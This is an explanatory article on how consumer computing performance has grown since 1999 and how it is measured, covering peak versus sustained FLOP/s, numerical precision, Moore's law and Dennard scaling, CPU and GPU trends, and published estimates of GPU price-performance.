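# The growth of consumer computing performance and how to measure computing capability

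## What does it mean to measure a computer's performance?

Computer performance is the amount of work a computer does in a given time. Engineers measure it by counting the arithmetic operations a chip could do each second, or by timing the same program on different machines, and they often divide the result by price or electrical power. Personal computers, graphics cards, game consoles and phones have become thousands of times faster since the late 1990s, but estimates of the increase can vary widely depending on the measure. Governments have also written performance thresholds into law, mostly to control who may buy powerful machines, and ordinary products keep exceeding them.

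### Processors, cores and clocks

A processor is a chip that carries out a program's instructions, such as adding two numbers, fetching a number from memory, or jumping to a different instruction if a result is zero. Its clock is a steady electrical signal that keeps its circuits in step. The clock rate is the number of cycles, or ticks of the clock, per second, so 400 megahertz (MHz) means 400 million cycles a second and 2.4 gigahertz (GHz) means 2.4 billion. A core is a part of the processor that can follow its own stream of instructions. A typical personal computer in 1999 had one core, and current ones often have a dozen or more.

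The central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose processor that runs the operating system and most programs. Designers build it to finish a single chain of instructions quickly, even when each step depends on the one before. The graphics processing unit (GPU) began as a chip for drawing images. Drawing repeats the same calculation for millions of points on the screen, so a GPU has thousands of simple arithmetic units that work at the same time. This design also suits AI models, which mostly require multiplication and addition on large tables of numbers. Recent laptops also have a neural processing unit (NPU), a smaller block that does this AI arithmetic at low power on numbers stored in few bits, so that blurring the background of a video call does not drain the battery.

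For years, manufacturers advertised computers by their clock rate, which is a poor guide to performance because chips differ in how much they do per cycle. The G4, which Apple put into its desktop Macs in 1999, could execute 20 operations per cycle, while conventional processors executed one to three instructions, according to Electronic Design's *Next Generation PowerPC CPU Folds Vector Processing Engine*. Apple (1999) claimed that a 500 MHz G4 ran 2.94 times as fast as Intel's 600 MHz Pentium III. That figure favors the G4 because it is an average over tests that Apple selected, but a chip with a slower clock can clearly be faster.

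Core counts need the same care. NVIDIA, the largest GPU maker, advertises 21,760 "CUDA cores" on its GeForce RTX 5090, a 2025 gaming card. HWCooling's *Blackwell* points out that these are lanes, arithmetic units that work in groups, with each group applying one instruction to many numbers at once. The card's closest equivalent to a CPU core is a block of 128 lanes, and it has 170 such blocks.

### Floating-point numbers and precision

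Computers store whole numbers exactly. They mostly use floating point, a binary version of scientific notation, for numbers that are very large, very small or have a fractional part. Each floating-point number has a sign, a string of significant digits and an exponent that sets where the point goes.

Precision is the number of bits (binary digits) used to store each number. A 64-bit number holds about 16 decimal digits, a 32-bit number about seven, and a 16-bit number about three. Four bits allow only 16 different patterns. Higher precision matters in simulations where small errors add up over millions of steps. For games, 32 bits are enough, and many AI models work well with 8 or even 4. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less data transfer to and from memory, so a chip of a given size can process many more of them per second. A performance figure therefore means little unless it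 states the precision used.

### FLOP and FLOP/s

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. It measures an amount of work, as a kilometre measures a distance. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures a rate of work, as kilometres per hour measure a speed. Many writers use "FLOPS" for both. This causes confusion because some of the laws discussed later limit a chip's rate, while others limit the total arithmetic used to train an AI model.

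Solving a system of n linear equations in n unknowns by the standard method takes about ⅔n³ floating-point operations (FLOP), so solving 10,000 equations takes about 670 billion FLOP on any machine. A computer that sustains one billion FLOP per second (FLOP/s) takes about eleven minutes, and one that sustains a trillion takes about two thirds of a second.

The amount of work does depend on the method, though. Strassen's algorithm multiplies tables of numbers with fewer operations than the standard method. The TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, uses a test called Linpack, which times each machine as it solves a large system of equations. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the rules forbid Strassen's algorithm because it would distort the true rate. The rate is a standard count of operations divided by the time taken, so a machine using the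 algorithm would get credit for arithmetic it never did. But it would also finish sooner, which is what most users care about.

### Peak performance

The figure that manufacturers quote most often is peak performance, the rate a chip would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy in every cycle. Nobody has to run anything to find it:

peak FLOP/s = arithmetic units × operations per unit per cycle × clock rate

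Apple sold the 400 MHz Power Mac G4 from August 1999 at $1,599. *G4 Is First PowerPC With AltiVec* (Gwennap, 1998) describes the chip's vector unit, which applies one instruction to several numbers at once. The unit has four lanes for 32-bit numbers, and each lane can start a multiply-add every cycle. A multiply-add computes a × b + c in one step, but by convention it counts as two operations. The peak is therefore 4 × 2 × 0.4 billion = 3.2 billion FLOP/s, which matches Gwennap's figure.

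The RTX 5090 has 21,760 lanes, each of which can do one multiply-add (two operations) per clock cycle. At 2.407 GHz, that comes to 104.8 trillion FLOP/s, which matches the 32-bit rate in NVIDIA's specifications.

| | Power Mac G4, 400 MHz (1999) | GeForce RTX 5090 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit lanes | 4 | 21,760 |
| Operations per lane per cycle | 2 | 2 |
| Clock rate | 0.4 GHz | 2.407 GHz |
| Peak at 32 bits | 3.2 billion FLOP/s | 104.8 trillion FLOP/s |
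| Peak at 64 bits | 0.8 billion FLOP/s | 1.6 trillion FLOP/s |
| Transistors | 10.5 million | 92.2 billion |
| Chip area | 83 mm² | 750 mm² |

At 32 bits the newer chip has nearly 33,000 times the peak of the older one. At 64 bits the ratio is about 2,000. The G4's vector unit cannot handle 64-bit numbers, so that work falls to a single separate unit. The RTX 5090 has only two 64-bit units in each block of 128 lanes, which NVIDIA includes so that programs needing them run correctly. (The table also sets the main processor of one machine against the graphics card of another, so it checks the formula and is not a fair history of progress.)

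With shorter numbers, by contrast, the 5090's ratings rise steeply. Its tensor cores, special units that multiply whole blocks of numbers, reach up to 419 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and 1,676 trillion at 4 bits. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* product page lists an even higher figure, 3,352 trillion "AI TOPS" (trillions of operations per second). NVIDIA gets this figure by doubling the 4-bit rate, assuming that the AI model's numbers include enough zeros, in the right places, for the chip to skip half the work. Legitimate ratings for the same card can therefore differ by a factor of about 2,000.

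The formula also requires choosing a clock rate, because modern chips vary theirs with load and temperature. NVIDIA uses the "boost" rate. At the card's base rate of 2.01 GHz, the 32-bit peak would be about 87 trillion FLOP/s, a sixth less than at the boost rate.

### Peak and sustained performance

TOP500 calls theoretical peak performance a "paper computation" and compares it to the speed of light, a limit that no program will exceed. Netlib's lecture slide *Theoretical Peak Performance* describes it as the speed "the vendor is guaranteed never to exceed". But the limit holds only at the stated clock rate, and a chip running above that rate can exceed its rated peak.

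Sustained performance is the rate a machine reaches on a real program, and it depends on the program as much as on the machine. For example, LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, has 13.79 million cores running at 1.55 GHz and a peak of 2.736 exaflop/s (an exaflop/s is a billion billion FLOP/s), which by the formula means 128 64-bit operations per core per cycle. On Linpack it reached 2.198 exaflop/s, or 80 percent of peak, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). On HPCG, a test with memory traffic closer to that of many scientific programs, it reached 0.022 exaflop/s, or 0.8 percent of peak, mostly because of time spent waiting for data. Both results were the highest in the world, and Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reported the same figures for the November list.

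Advertisers switch between the two kinds of figure with little warning. In 1999 Apple claimed "over one gigaflop of sustained performance" (a gigaflop is a billion FLOP/s) for the G4, without naming the program or the clock rate. Eleven months later, Apple (2000) said a 450 MHz G4 could perform more than three billion calculations per second. The formula gives 3.6 billion for that chip. A buyer who compared the two announcements might have concluded that Macs had tripled in speed within a year, but Apple's earlier line-up had also included a 450 MHz model.

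### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

People often explain why computers got faster by citing two regularities in chip-making. The first, Moore's law, concerns the number of transistors, the tiny switches from which engineers build chips. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then research director at Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Each point was the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component. That number was doubling every year, and Moore projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling about every two years, the version people usually quote. Moore's law doesn't predict speed, though WikiChip notes that people often misread it as a law about performance and clock frequency. Extra transistors make a program faster only if designers turn them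 into something the program can use. The G4's vector unit, for example, took up about a fifth of the chip. Motorola, the chip's maker, measured gains of 9 to 15 times on image processing, encryption and similar work, but only programs rewritten for the vector unit benefited.

Dennard scaling describes how transistors can shrink without producing more heat per unit of area. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out the rules in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. Suppose engineers divide a transistor's length, width and operating voltage by a factor k. Its capacitance, the charge it must move per volt, also falls by k, and it can switch k times as often. Power is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency, so the power per transistor falls by k × k² ÷ k = k². The area also falls by k², so the heat per square millimetre stays the same. Shape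 of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) argues that without this, chips with ever more transistors would eventually have melted. Dennard's rules are more closely related to speed than Moore's law is, because smaller transistors switch faster. But they describe the clock rate that a given amount of cooling permits, not how much a program gets done in each cycle.

The scaling broke down in the mid-2000s, when engineers could no longer lower the voltage in step with size without current leaking through transistors that were meant to be off. The two worked examples show the effects. The G4 gave off less than 8 watts from 83 mm², or under 0.1 watts per square millimetre. The RTX 5090 draws up to 575 watts for a 750 mm² chip, or nearly 0.8 watts per square millimetre, though that includes the memory and the rest of the card. The clock accounts for a factor of six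 in the 33,000-fold rise in 32-bit peak between them, and the number of lanes accounts for the remaining factor of about 5,400.

### From growth rates to doubling times

Some authors report progress as growth per year and others as a doubling time. Converting is simple. If a quantity grows by a fraction g each year, it reaches (1 + g)ᵀ times its starting value after T years. Setting that equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

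T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

From the G4 to the RTX 5090, the transistor count rose about 8,800-fold in 25.4 years, or 43 percent a year. At that rate, the count doubles about every 1.9 years (ln 2 / ln 1.43 = 0.693 / 0.358), close to Moore's two years. Part of the increase came from chip size, since the newer chip is nine times as large. The number of transistors per square millimetre doubled only about every 2.6 years.

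### What the number is for

Someone choosing a machine wants to know how fast it will run their own programs. TOP500 advises testing those programs and treating a Linpack score as one point of reference. Peak figures help little, except to rule out machines that could not be fast enough.

Tracking progress over decades requires a measure that works on both old and new machines. TOP500 has ranked systems by Linpack since 1993, always with 64-bit arithmetic, so its lists are still comparable. But a fixed measure can become less representative of what people do with computers. LineShine ranks first on Linpack but fourth on a version of the test that allows shorter numbers. On that version, El Capitan, an American machine with built-in GPUs, is more than twice as fast as LineShine.

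Legislators and regulators need a measure that lets a company determine whether a rule covers its product before shipping it, and lets an official check the answer without owning the machine. Peak performance suits this well, because anyone can compute it from a data sheet and no seller can lower it by running a test badly. The American export limit that applied to the Power Mac G4 in 1999 used this kind of measure. But such a limit treats two chips with the same peak alike, even if one runs the programs that worried the rule's drafters much faster than the other.

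## How much faster have consumer machines become since the late 1990s?

A desktop processor today runs an ordinary program about 110 times as fast as one from 1999. Its peak arithmetic rate has grown about 1,400-fold, and measuring the graphics card instead gives the 33,000-fold rise from the Power Mac G4 to the RTX 5090. All three figures are defensible. They differ because designers ran short of ways to execute a single chain of instructions faster, so they used transistors to do many operations at once.

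### The slowdown in processor speed

The first figure comes from *Computer Architecture*, the standard textbook that John Hennessy and David Patterson started in 1990. Its latest edition opens with *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2026), a chapter that charts processor speed from 1978 to about 2022. The yardstick is SPEC's integer benchmark, a set of real programs that work mostly on whole numbers. Growth falls into stages:

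| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years | Faster clocks, more work per cycle |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years | Heat stopped the clock; cores multiplied |
| 2011–2015 | under 12% | over 6 years | Programs could not use more cores |
| Since 2015 | 9% | 8 years | Moore's law slowed |

Compounding these rates from 1999, and assuming the last one holds until 2026, gives 1.52⁴ × 1.23⁸ × 1.12⁴ × 1.09¹¹, or a factor of about 110. That is nearly seven doublings in 27 years, with more than two in the first four years and fewer than one and a half in the last eleven.

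The 9 percent figure is based on more machines than the 3.5 percent a year, a doubling every 20 years, that many articles still quote. The lower figure comes from the textbook's previous edition, whose chart had only about two years of data for the period since 2015. The 9 percent probably overstates the gain for a single core, though, because the fastest results since 2007 come from compilers that automatically split the work across several cores.

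Clock rate drove most of the early growth. It rose almost 40 percent a year from 1986 to 2003, so only about 9 percent a year (1.52 ÷ 1.40) came from doing more work per cycle. Intel's clock rates tripled in under three years, from 1 GHz with the Pentium III in 2000 to 3.06 GHz with the Pentium 4 in 2002. Then Dennard scaling failed, so raising the clock rate made chips hotter. The Xeon E-2388G, a 2021 processor on the same chart, tops out at 5.1 GHz, only two thirds higher than the Pentium 4 reached 19 years earlier.

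Besides heat, designers faced a second limit. They had been making processors faster by having them run independent instructions at the same time, and by 2003 they had used most of the opportunities for this in ordinary programs. In 2004 Intel canceled its fastest single-core designs and joined other makers in putting several cores on a chip.

More cores help only where a programmer or a compiler can divide the work. Amdahl's law gives the limit. If a fraction s of a job has to run in sequence, n cores speed the job up by a factor of

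1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If 10 percent of a program's single-core running time is work that can't be split across cores, eight cores run the program 4.7 times as fast as one core, and 16 cores run it 6.4 times as fast. The speed-up can't exceed 10 times, however many cores are used.

The textbook's case that Moore's law has slowed is less clear-cut than its case about heat. Extending the trend from an Intel chip of about 2010 would give a 2022 processor 105.9 billion transistors, about five times the 20 billion in Apple's M2 of that year. But the M2 is a modest laptop chip. The RTX 4090, a gaming card released the same year, has about 76 billion, and the forecast is 1.4 times that. Transistor counts kept growing in chips too large and hot for a laptop.

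The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) warned that the exponential growth behind the industry was ending, and listed heat, energy costs and slow memory among the causes. That forecast has held up well for single processors but was premature for graphics chips.

### More cores, wider units and graphics cards

AMD's Ryzen 9 9950X, a desktop processor from August 2024, uses its additional transistors partly for more cores and wider vector units. It has 16 cores, and the vector units in each core can start a multiply-add on 32 numbers per cycle. Counting each multiply-add as two operations, the peak at the base clock of 4.3 GHz is 16 × 32 × 2 × 4.3 billion, or 4.4 trillion FLOP/s. That is roughly 1,400 times the peak of the 400 MHz Power Mac G4, with a factor of about 11 from the clock, 8 from the wider vector units and 16 from the extra cores. Much of the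 gap between 1,400 and 110 comes from capacity that an ordinary program leaves idle.

Game consoles had chips with many parallel arithmetic units early on. The main chip in Sony's PlayStation 2 has ten multiply-add units running at 300 MHz, according to the specification printed in Game Developer. At two operations each per cycle, they can do 6 billion FLOP/s. Sony's figure of 6.2 billion presumably counts the dividers too. When the console went on sale in Japan in March 2000, the fastest Power Mac had a 500 MHz G4 with a peak of 4 billion FLOP/s. The Power Mac cost $3,499 (Apple, 2000), while the PlayStation 2 cost $299 in America.

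Graphics cards sped up much more. NVIDIA's cards used different circuits for different stages of drawing until November 2006, when the GeForce 8800 GTX replaced them with identical units that could also run programs unrelated to graphics. TechPowerUp lists 128 of these units at 1.35 GHz, which gives 346 billion FLOP/s. The card had 681 million transistors, compared with 278 million in its predecessor, the GeForce 7900, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia fires away with new Geforce 8800 GPU*.

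The table below lists twelve machines and parts. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can move to and from its memory each second.

| Machine | Year | Launch price | Peak at 32 bits (billion FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power Mac G4, 400 MHz | 1999 | $1,599 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| PlayStation 2 | 2000 | $299 | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Power Mac G4, two 1 GHz chips | 2002 | $2,999 | 16 | 1.1 |
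| GeForce 8800 GTX | 2006 | $599 | 346 | 86 |
| PlayStation 4 | 2013 | $399 | 1,840 | 176 |
| GeForce RTX 3090 | 2020 | $1,499 | 35,600 | 936 |
| PlayStation 5 | 2020 | $499 | 10,300 | 448 |
| GeForce RTX 3060 | 2021 | $329 | 12,700 | 360 |
| GeForce RTX 4090 | 2022 | $1,599 | 82,600 | 1,008 |
| Ryzen 9 9950X | 2024 | $649 | 4,400 | 90 |
| GeForce RTX 5090 | 2025 | $1,999 | 104,800 | 1,792 |
| GeForce RTX 5070 | 2025 | $549 | 30,900 | 672 |

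The figures for the Power Macs, the 8800 GTX and the Ryzen are calculated with the peak formula, and the others are the makers' ratings. Apple advertised 15 gigaflops for the dual 1 GHz Mac, slightly less than the formula gives. The PlayStation 2's rating covers its main processor, while the ratings for the two later PlayStations cover their graphics units. Prices for graphics cards and processors exclude the rest of the computer. Phones are not included because their makers seldom publish peak 32-bit figures.

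Doubling times depend heavily on which rows one pairs:

| Pair | Years apart | Growth in peak | Peak doubles every | Bandwidth doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power Mac G4 (1999) to Ryzen 9 9950X | 25.0 | 1,400× | 2.4 years | 3.7 years |
| GeForce 8800 GTX to RTX 5090 | 18.2 | 303× | 2.2 years | 4.2 years |
| PlayStation 4 to PlayStation 5 | 7.0 | 5.6× | 2.8 years | 5.2 years |
| Power Mac G4 (1999) to RTX 5090 | 25.4 | 33,000× | 1.7 years | 2.3 years |

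The last pair looks fastest, but it is the only one that compares two different kinds of chip, a processor and a graphics card. The RTX 5090 has 24 times the peak of the Ryzen, which went on sale only five months earlier. Switching to a graphics card therefore accounts for about four and a half of the 15 doublings between the G4 and the 5090, and progress in processors accounts for the other ten and a half or so. The 1999 Power Mac also had a graphics chip, an ATI Rage 128, but it could do little except draw, and the starting figure does not include its arithmetic.

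Whether it is fair to compare an older processor with a newer graphics card depends on the program. People who train AI models or render films at home did move from the processor to the graphics card, and got a large part of the 33,000-fold speedup. The speedup for compiling software or recalculating a spreadsheet is much closer to 110-fold.

Memory speed has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed in every pair. The G4 could do four operations for each byte its memory delivered, and the RTX 5090 can do 58. A program that needs a new number from memory every few operations has therefore sped up far less than peak arithmetic speed has.

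Graphics cards have also improved unevenly. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* lists peak 32-bit throughput for the RTX 4090 that is 132 percent higher than for the RTX 3090, released two years earlier. The RTX 5090 came a little more than two years after the 4090 and raised the peak by only 27 percent. At that latest rate, peak throughput would take about six and a half years to double. Most of the 27 percent gain came from size, since the 5090's chip is 22 percent larger than the 4090's and uses the same manufacturing process.

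### The machines people own

The table lists hardware that consumers could buy, most of it expensive. Valve's monthly survey of computers used by customers of its game store, Steam, gives a better idea of what people have. In November 2026, the most common graphics card in the survey was the RTX 5070, found in 3.68 percent of systems, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026). Its peak performance is less than a third of the RTX 5090's and slightly below that of the RTX 3090 from 2020, so by this measure the most popular card is about six years behind the best one.

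Most of the surveyed machines are weaker still. The most common graphics memory size is 8 GB, at 35 percent, and only 2.3 percent of machines have 24 GB, although the RTX 3090 offered that much six years earlier. Eight-core processors are the most common, at 29 percent, followed by six-core ones at 27 percent. The Ryzen's 16 cores are unusual even among gamers. Office and family computers, most of which never run Steam, are probably slower than the surveyed machines.

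The survey's ranking of individual cards deserves little weight. Lilly (2026), in *GeForce RTX 3060 Surges Past RTX 5070 In Wild Steam Survey Reversal*, put the five-year-old RTX 3060 first in October and attributed this to a change in which regions took part. Schroth (2026), in *November Steam Survey*, reported a tie in October, with both cards at 3.78 percent. TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) has the RTX 5070 rising by 0.12 points to 3.68 percent in November, which would put it at 3.56 percent in October. These gaps are too small to show which card people are buying.

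PassMark has the longest-running record for processors. The company sells a benchmark program that gives each machine one overall score, and it averages the scores that users upload. Each year's average covers whichever machines people tested that year, old or new. In 2024 the average desktop score rose 9.5 percent and the average laptop score 13.9 percent.

Then, early in 2025, both fell. Tom's Hardware's *PassMark sees the first yearly drop in average CPU performance* (2025) called it the first decline since the series began in 2004. The averages appear in The FPS Review's *PassMark Reports Its First Yearly Drop in Average CPU Performance Since 2004* (2025):

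| | 2024 average | Samples | Early 2025 average | Samples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktops | 26,436 | 186,053 | 26,311 | 47,810 | −0.5% |
| Laptops | 14,632 | 101,316 | 14,130 | 25,541 | −3.4% |

*New benchmark shows CPUs are getting slower for the first time* (Tom's Guide, 2025) lists several causes that PassMark suggested on X: people buying cheaper or more power-efficient computers, differences between Windows 10 and Windows 11, and bloatware, the unwanted software that slows many new machines. TechSpot (2025) was more pessimistic, suggesting that AMD's and Intel's processors may have stopped getting faster. It contrasted the dip with a 58.6 percent jump that it credited to one AMD workstation chip from 2023. That contrast is almost certainly a mistake, because PassMark keeps a separate chart of the fastest processor so far, and one new chip can raise that record by half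 while hardly changing the average.

The data are also too limited to support the plateau theory. Notebookcheck's *New AMD and Intel chips fail to prevent first-time CPU performance stagnation* (2025) pointed out that the 2025 figures covered about six weeks, while the 2024 figures covered a full year. PassMark had already posted that it did not remember such an effect from partial-year data in earlier years. But PassMark also warns in its notes to *Year on Year Performance* that figures from the first few weeks of a year are less accurate than those from the end.

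A small change in the mix of machines tested could produce the dip. If seven average laptops in every 100 tested were replaced by machines with half the average score, the overall average would fall by 3.5 percent, even if no processor on sale had become slower. Replacing one machine in a hundred would be enough to produce the desktop dip. A shift of that size toward cheap laptops is plausible and fits PassMark's first suggestion. Only the full-year averages could show whether the fall lasted, and all of these reports came out too early to include them.

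### Data-centre GPUs

NVIDIA also sells GPUs for servers, whose buyers accept far higher prices and power bills. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) collected specifications for 102 of these chips from 2007 to 2025. They fitted an exponential curve to each specification, once for all the chips and once for only the best chip of each year.

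| Quantity | Doubling time, all chips | Doubling time, best chip each year |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at 16 bits | 1.43 years | 1.32 years |
| Peak at 32 bits | 1.67 years | about 1.5 years |
| Peak at 64 bits (chips with many 64-bit units) | 2.05 years | about 2 years |
| Memory size | 3.29 years | 2.66 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.41 years | 2.68 years |
| Launch price | 5.03 years | 3.39 years |
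| Rated power | about 15 years | 8.45 years |

Gaming cards have improved more slowly than server chips, but part of the wide gap comes from differences in how performance is counted. From the 8800 GTX to the RTX 5090, 32-bit performance doubled every 2.2 years. The gaming table above leaves out tensor cores, whereas Del Sozzo and colleagues count them from 2017 on. Their later "32-bit" rates also rest on a shortened format with fewer significant digits, and for the earliest chips they use the 32-bit rate as the 16-bit one. Under the paper's 16-bit rule, gaming cards went from 346 billion FLOP/s in 2006 to 419 trillion in 2025, doubling every 1.8 years, which is still slower than the server chips but much closer.

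Some of the remaining gap comes from higher prices and power use. The best server chip used 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025, while gaming cards went from 155 to 575 watts. The best server chip's price also rose by almost 23 percent a year. In addition, NVIDIA's newest server GPUs join two chips in one package, which the paper counts as one GPU.

The peak 16-bit performance of the best chips has grown by 68.7 percent a year, only slightly slower than the growth earlier research found for Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s. Improvement that fast now occurs in expensive server chips doing low-precision arithmetic rather than in home computers. NVIDIA's admirers sometimes overstate the growth by citing "Huang's law", named after the company's chief executive, which compares 16-bit rates on older chips with 4-bit rates on newer ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that this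 nearly doubles the apparent progress.

NVIDIA's best chips have become slower at 64-bit arithmetic since the H100 of 2022. The B300 peaks at about 1.25 trillion 64-bit FLOP/s, which is less than the RTX 5090, a gaming card. AMD's best chip of 2025 has a 64-bit peak 63 times as high as the B300's. NVIDIA used the chip area for the lower-precision arithmetic that AI customers pay for.

### From supercomputer to desktop

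People often describe a new machine by the old supercomputer it matches. *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* opens with an $800 phone that matches the performance of the world's fastest computer of 2000, which cost more than $100 million. In the book's sixth edition, Hennessy and Patterson had matched a phone under $500 with the fastest computer of 1993. Both comparisons put the lag at about 26 years, counting from the editions' copyright dates, but neither specifies how performance was measured. The record in 2000 was 4.9 trillion FLOP/s on Linpack, using 64-bit arithmetic. Even the RTX 5090 peaks at a third of that rate at 64 bits, so the phone comparison must be based on arithmetic with shorter numbers or on some other kind of work.

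A more careful way to estimate the lag is to take a consumer machine's peak and find the latest Linpack record that it exceeds.

| Machine | Record passed, using its 32-bit peak | Lag | Record passed, using its 64-bit peak | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power Mac G4 (1999) | 1988 | 11 years | 1983 | 16 years |
| GeForce 8800 GTX (2006) | 1996 | 10 years | no 64-bit units | – |
| GeForce RTX 5090 (2025) | 2004 | 21 years | 1997 | 28 years |

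The 64-bit columns give the fairer comparison, because Linpack uses 64-bit numbers. Both sets of columns overstate the consumer machine's relative speed, because they compare its theoretical peak with a speed the supercomputer actually reached. But this bias is in the same direction in every row, and the lag has grown by ten years or more in both sets.

Supercomputers improved faster than home computers because their builders can keep adding chips, while a home computer has one processor and usually one graphics card. The Linpack record doubled about every 13 months from 1997 to 2012, and has since doubled about every two years, roughly the pace of gaming cards. The time it takes a gaming card to match a supercomputer record will probably still grow for a while, because cards have only now reached the records of 2004, and the records rose quickly from then until 2012. If the cards' 32-bit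 peak keeps doubling every 2.2 years, a gaming card will pass the 2012 record in about 2041, 29 years after it was set.

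## How much computing does a dollar buy?

The RTX 5090 has 27 percent higher peak performance than the RTX 4090 but cost 25 percent more at launch, so both cards provided about 52 billion FLOP/s per dollar. This ratio, called price-performance, matters more than raw speed to anyone with a fixed budget. It is also harder to measure, because people can disagree about which price to use as well as how to measure speed. Even for graphics cards alone, published estimates of how long price-performance takes to double range from about 1.5 years to more than five.

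### What goes into the ratio

At launch prices, the GeForce 8800 GTX offered 0.58 billion FLOP/s per dollar in 2006, and the RTX 5090 offered 52 billion in 2025. That is a 91-fold gain, or a doubling every 2.8 years. Peak speed doubled every 2.2 years, but the newer card cost more than three times as much.

Those prices are not adjusted for inflation. US consumer prices rose by nearly 60 percent between the two launches, so $599 in 2006 was worth about $945 in 2025. After adjustment, the gain is 143-fold and the doubling time is 2.5 years. The adjustment uses an index made up largely of rent, food and fuel because nobody publishes a comprehensive price index for AI goods, according to the notes to Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025). The team debated the problem and chose consumer prices, which at least show what else the money could have bought.

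Launch prices are easy to find, but shops often charge a different price. They discount old cards, and in a shortage they can charge several times the list price. Performance-per-dollar figures also usually leave out electricity. An RTX 5090 running at its full 575 watts all year uses about 5,000 kilowatt-hours, which costs around $860 at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, or more than 40% of the card's launch price.

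Numerical precision makes a bigger difference than any of this. An RTX 5090 gives 52 billion FLOP/s per dollar at 32 bits, 210 billion at 16 bits and 838 billion at 4 bits. An analyst also has to decide whether to fit a trend to every card or only to the best value at each date. Using every card includes many that a careful buyer would skip, but using only the best values makes the trend depend on a few bargains.

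### Estimates for graphics cards

In 2022 researchers at Epoch AI, an organization that tracks the growth of computing used for AI, merged two older datasets of graphics cards. They dropped cards released before 2006, mainly because most of them have no published FLOP/s rating. That left 470 cards from AMD, Intel and NVIDIA, released through 2021. The researchers fitted an exponential trend to the cards' peak 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar.

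| Cards | Number | Doubling time of FLOP/s per dollar | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, at 32 bits | 470 | 2.46 years | 2.24–2.72 |
| Used in machine learning, at 32 bits | 26 | 2.07 years | 1.54–3.13 |
| Best value each month, at 32 bits | 57 | 2.95 years | 2.54–3.52 |
| With 16-bit ratings | 91 | 2.30 years | 1.69–3.62 |

Researchers had used the 26 machine-learning cards to train well-known AI models. Their faster trend could easily be chance, since the confidence interval is wide. Epoch's researchers also suspected that AI labs bought better cards as their budgets grew each year, which would steepen the line even if hardware improved at the usual pace. They settled on a doubling time of about 2.5 years. They mention no inflation adjustment, and if the prices are unadjusted, correcting them would shorten this estimate to about 2.3 years.

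An earlier estimate of the growth rate was much lower. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), written mainly by Asya Bergal, found that the price of a given amount of 32-bit speed was falling tenfold about every 17 years. That is equivalent to FLOP/s per dollar doubling every 5.1 years (17 × log₁₀ 2). Bergal used 38,138 prices that shops had charged for 352 cards between 2011 and early 2020, and adjusted them for inflation. She removed the cheapest 5 percent to exclude one-off bargains, then tracked the best value that remained.

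Epoch's comparison table lists a doubling time of 4.4 years for Bergal, a figure that does not appear in her write-up. It seems to be the midpoint of two of her results, a tenfold fall every 17 years and, using launch prices, a tenfold fall every 12.5 years. The midpoint is 14.75 years, which converts to a doubling time of 4.4 years.

Several of the choices above help explain why Bergal's doubling time is 5.1 years and Epoch's is 2.46. Bergal tracked only the best-value cards, and Epoch's estimate lengthened to 2.95 years when its researchers did the same. Bergal's use of street prices explains some of the remaining gap. Over roughly the same period, 2011 to 2019, the price of computing fell tenfold every 17 years by her street prices and every 13.5 years by her launch prices. The cryptocurrency boom of 2017, when miners bought up graphics cards, is a poor explanation for her slow trend,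 because the trend up to the end of 2016 was almost as slow, at 16 years per tenfold fall.

The starting date probably matters as well. Epoch's data begin in 2006, just as graphics cards were becoming usable for general-purpose computing, and Bergal's street prices begin in 2011. One reader of Epoch's study guessed by eye that the points after 2008 alone would give a doubling time of more than four years. Nobody seems to have run that fit, but if the guess is right, the starting date would explain much of the difference between the estimates.

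Even Bergal's own estimates vary with precision. At 16 bits, she estimates that the price of computing falls tenfold every 10 years, so the computing a dollar buys doubles every 3.0 years. For 16-bit multiply-adds, which the new tensor cores did very quickly, she estimates a tenfold fall in about five years, or a doubling every 1.5 years. Epoch's researchers distrusted the multiply-add estimate because it rested on only nine data points. They found no significant difference between 16 and 32 bits in their own data, so they focused their study on 32-bit performance.

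One author later commented under a forum copy of the study that it still seemed accurate in a narrow technical sense but might have been "slightly wrong / misleading" more generally. AI developers had moved to tensor cores and lower-precision numbers, so a trend in 32-bit performance missed much of the computing their money bought. The team had known this when it published. The author had concluded from the work that computing was growing more slowly than people thought, but no longer believed this.

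That seems right for AI, but the 32-bit figure remains relevant for games, which still rely on 32-bit arithmetic. The extra gain from shorter numbers is also limited, since going from 32 bits to 4 takes only three halvings. Bergal made the related point that 16-bit speed may have become cheap quickly because chip designers were catching up after years of giving it little space.

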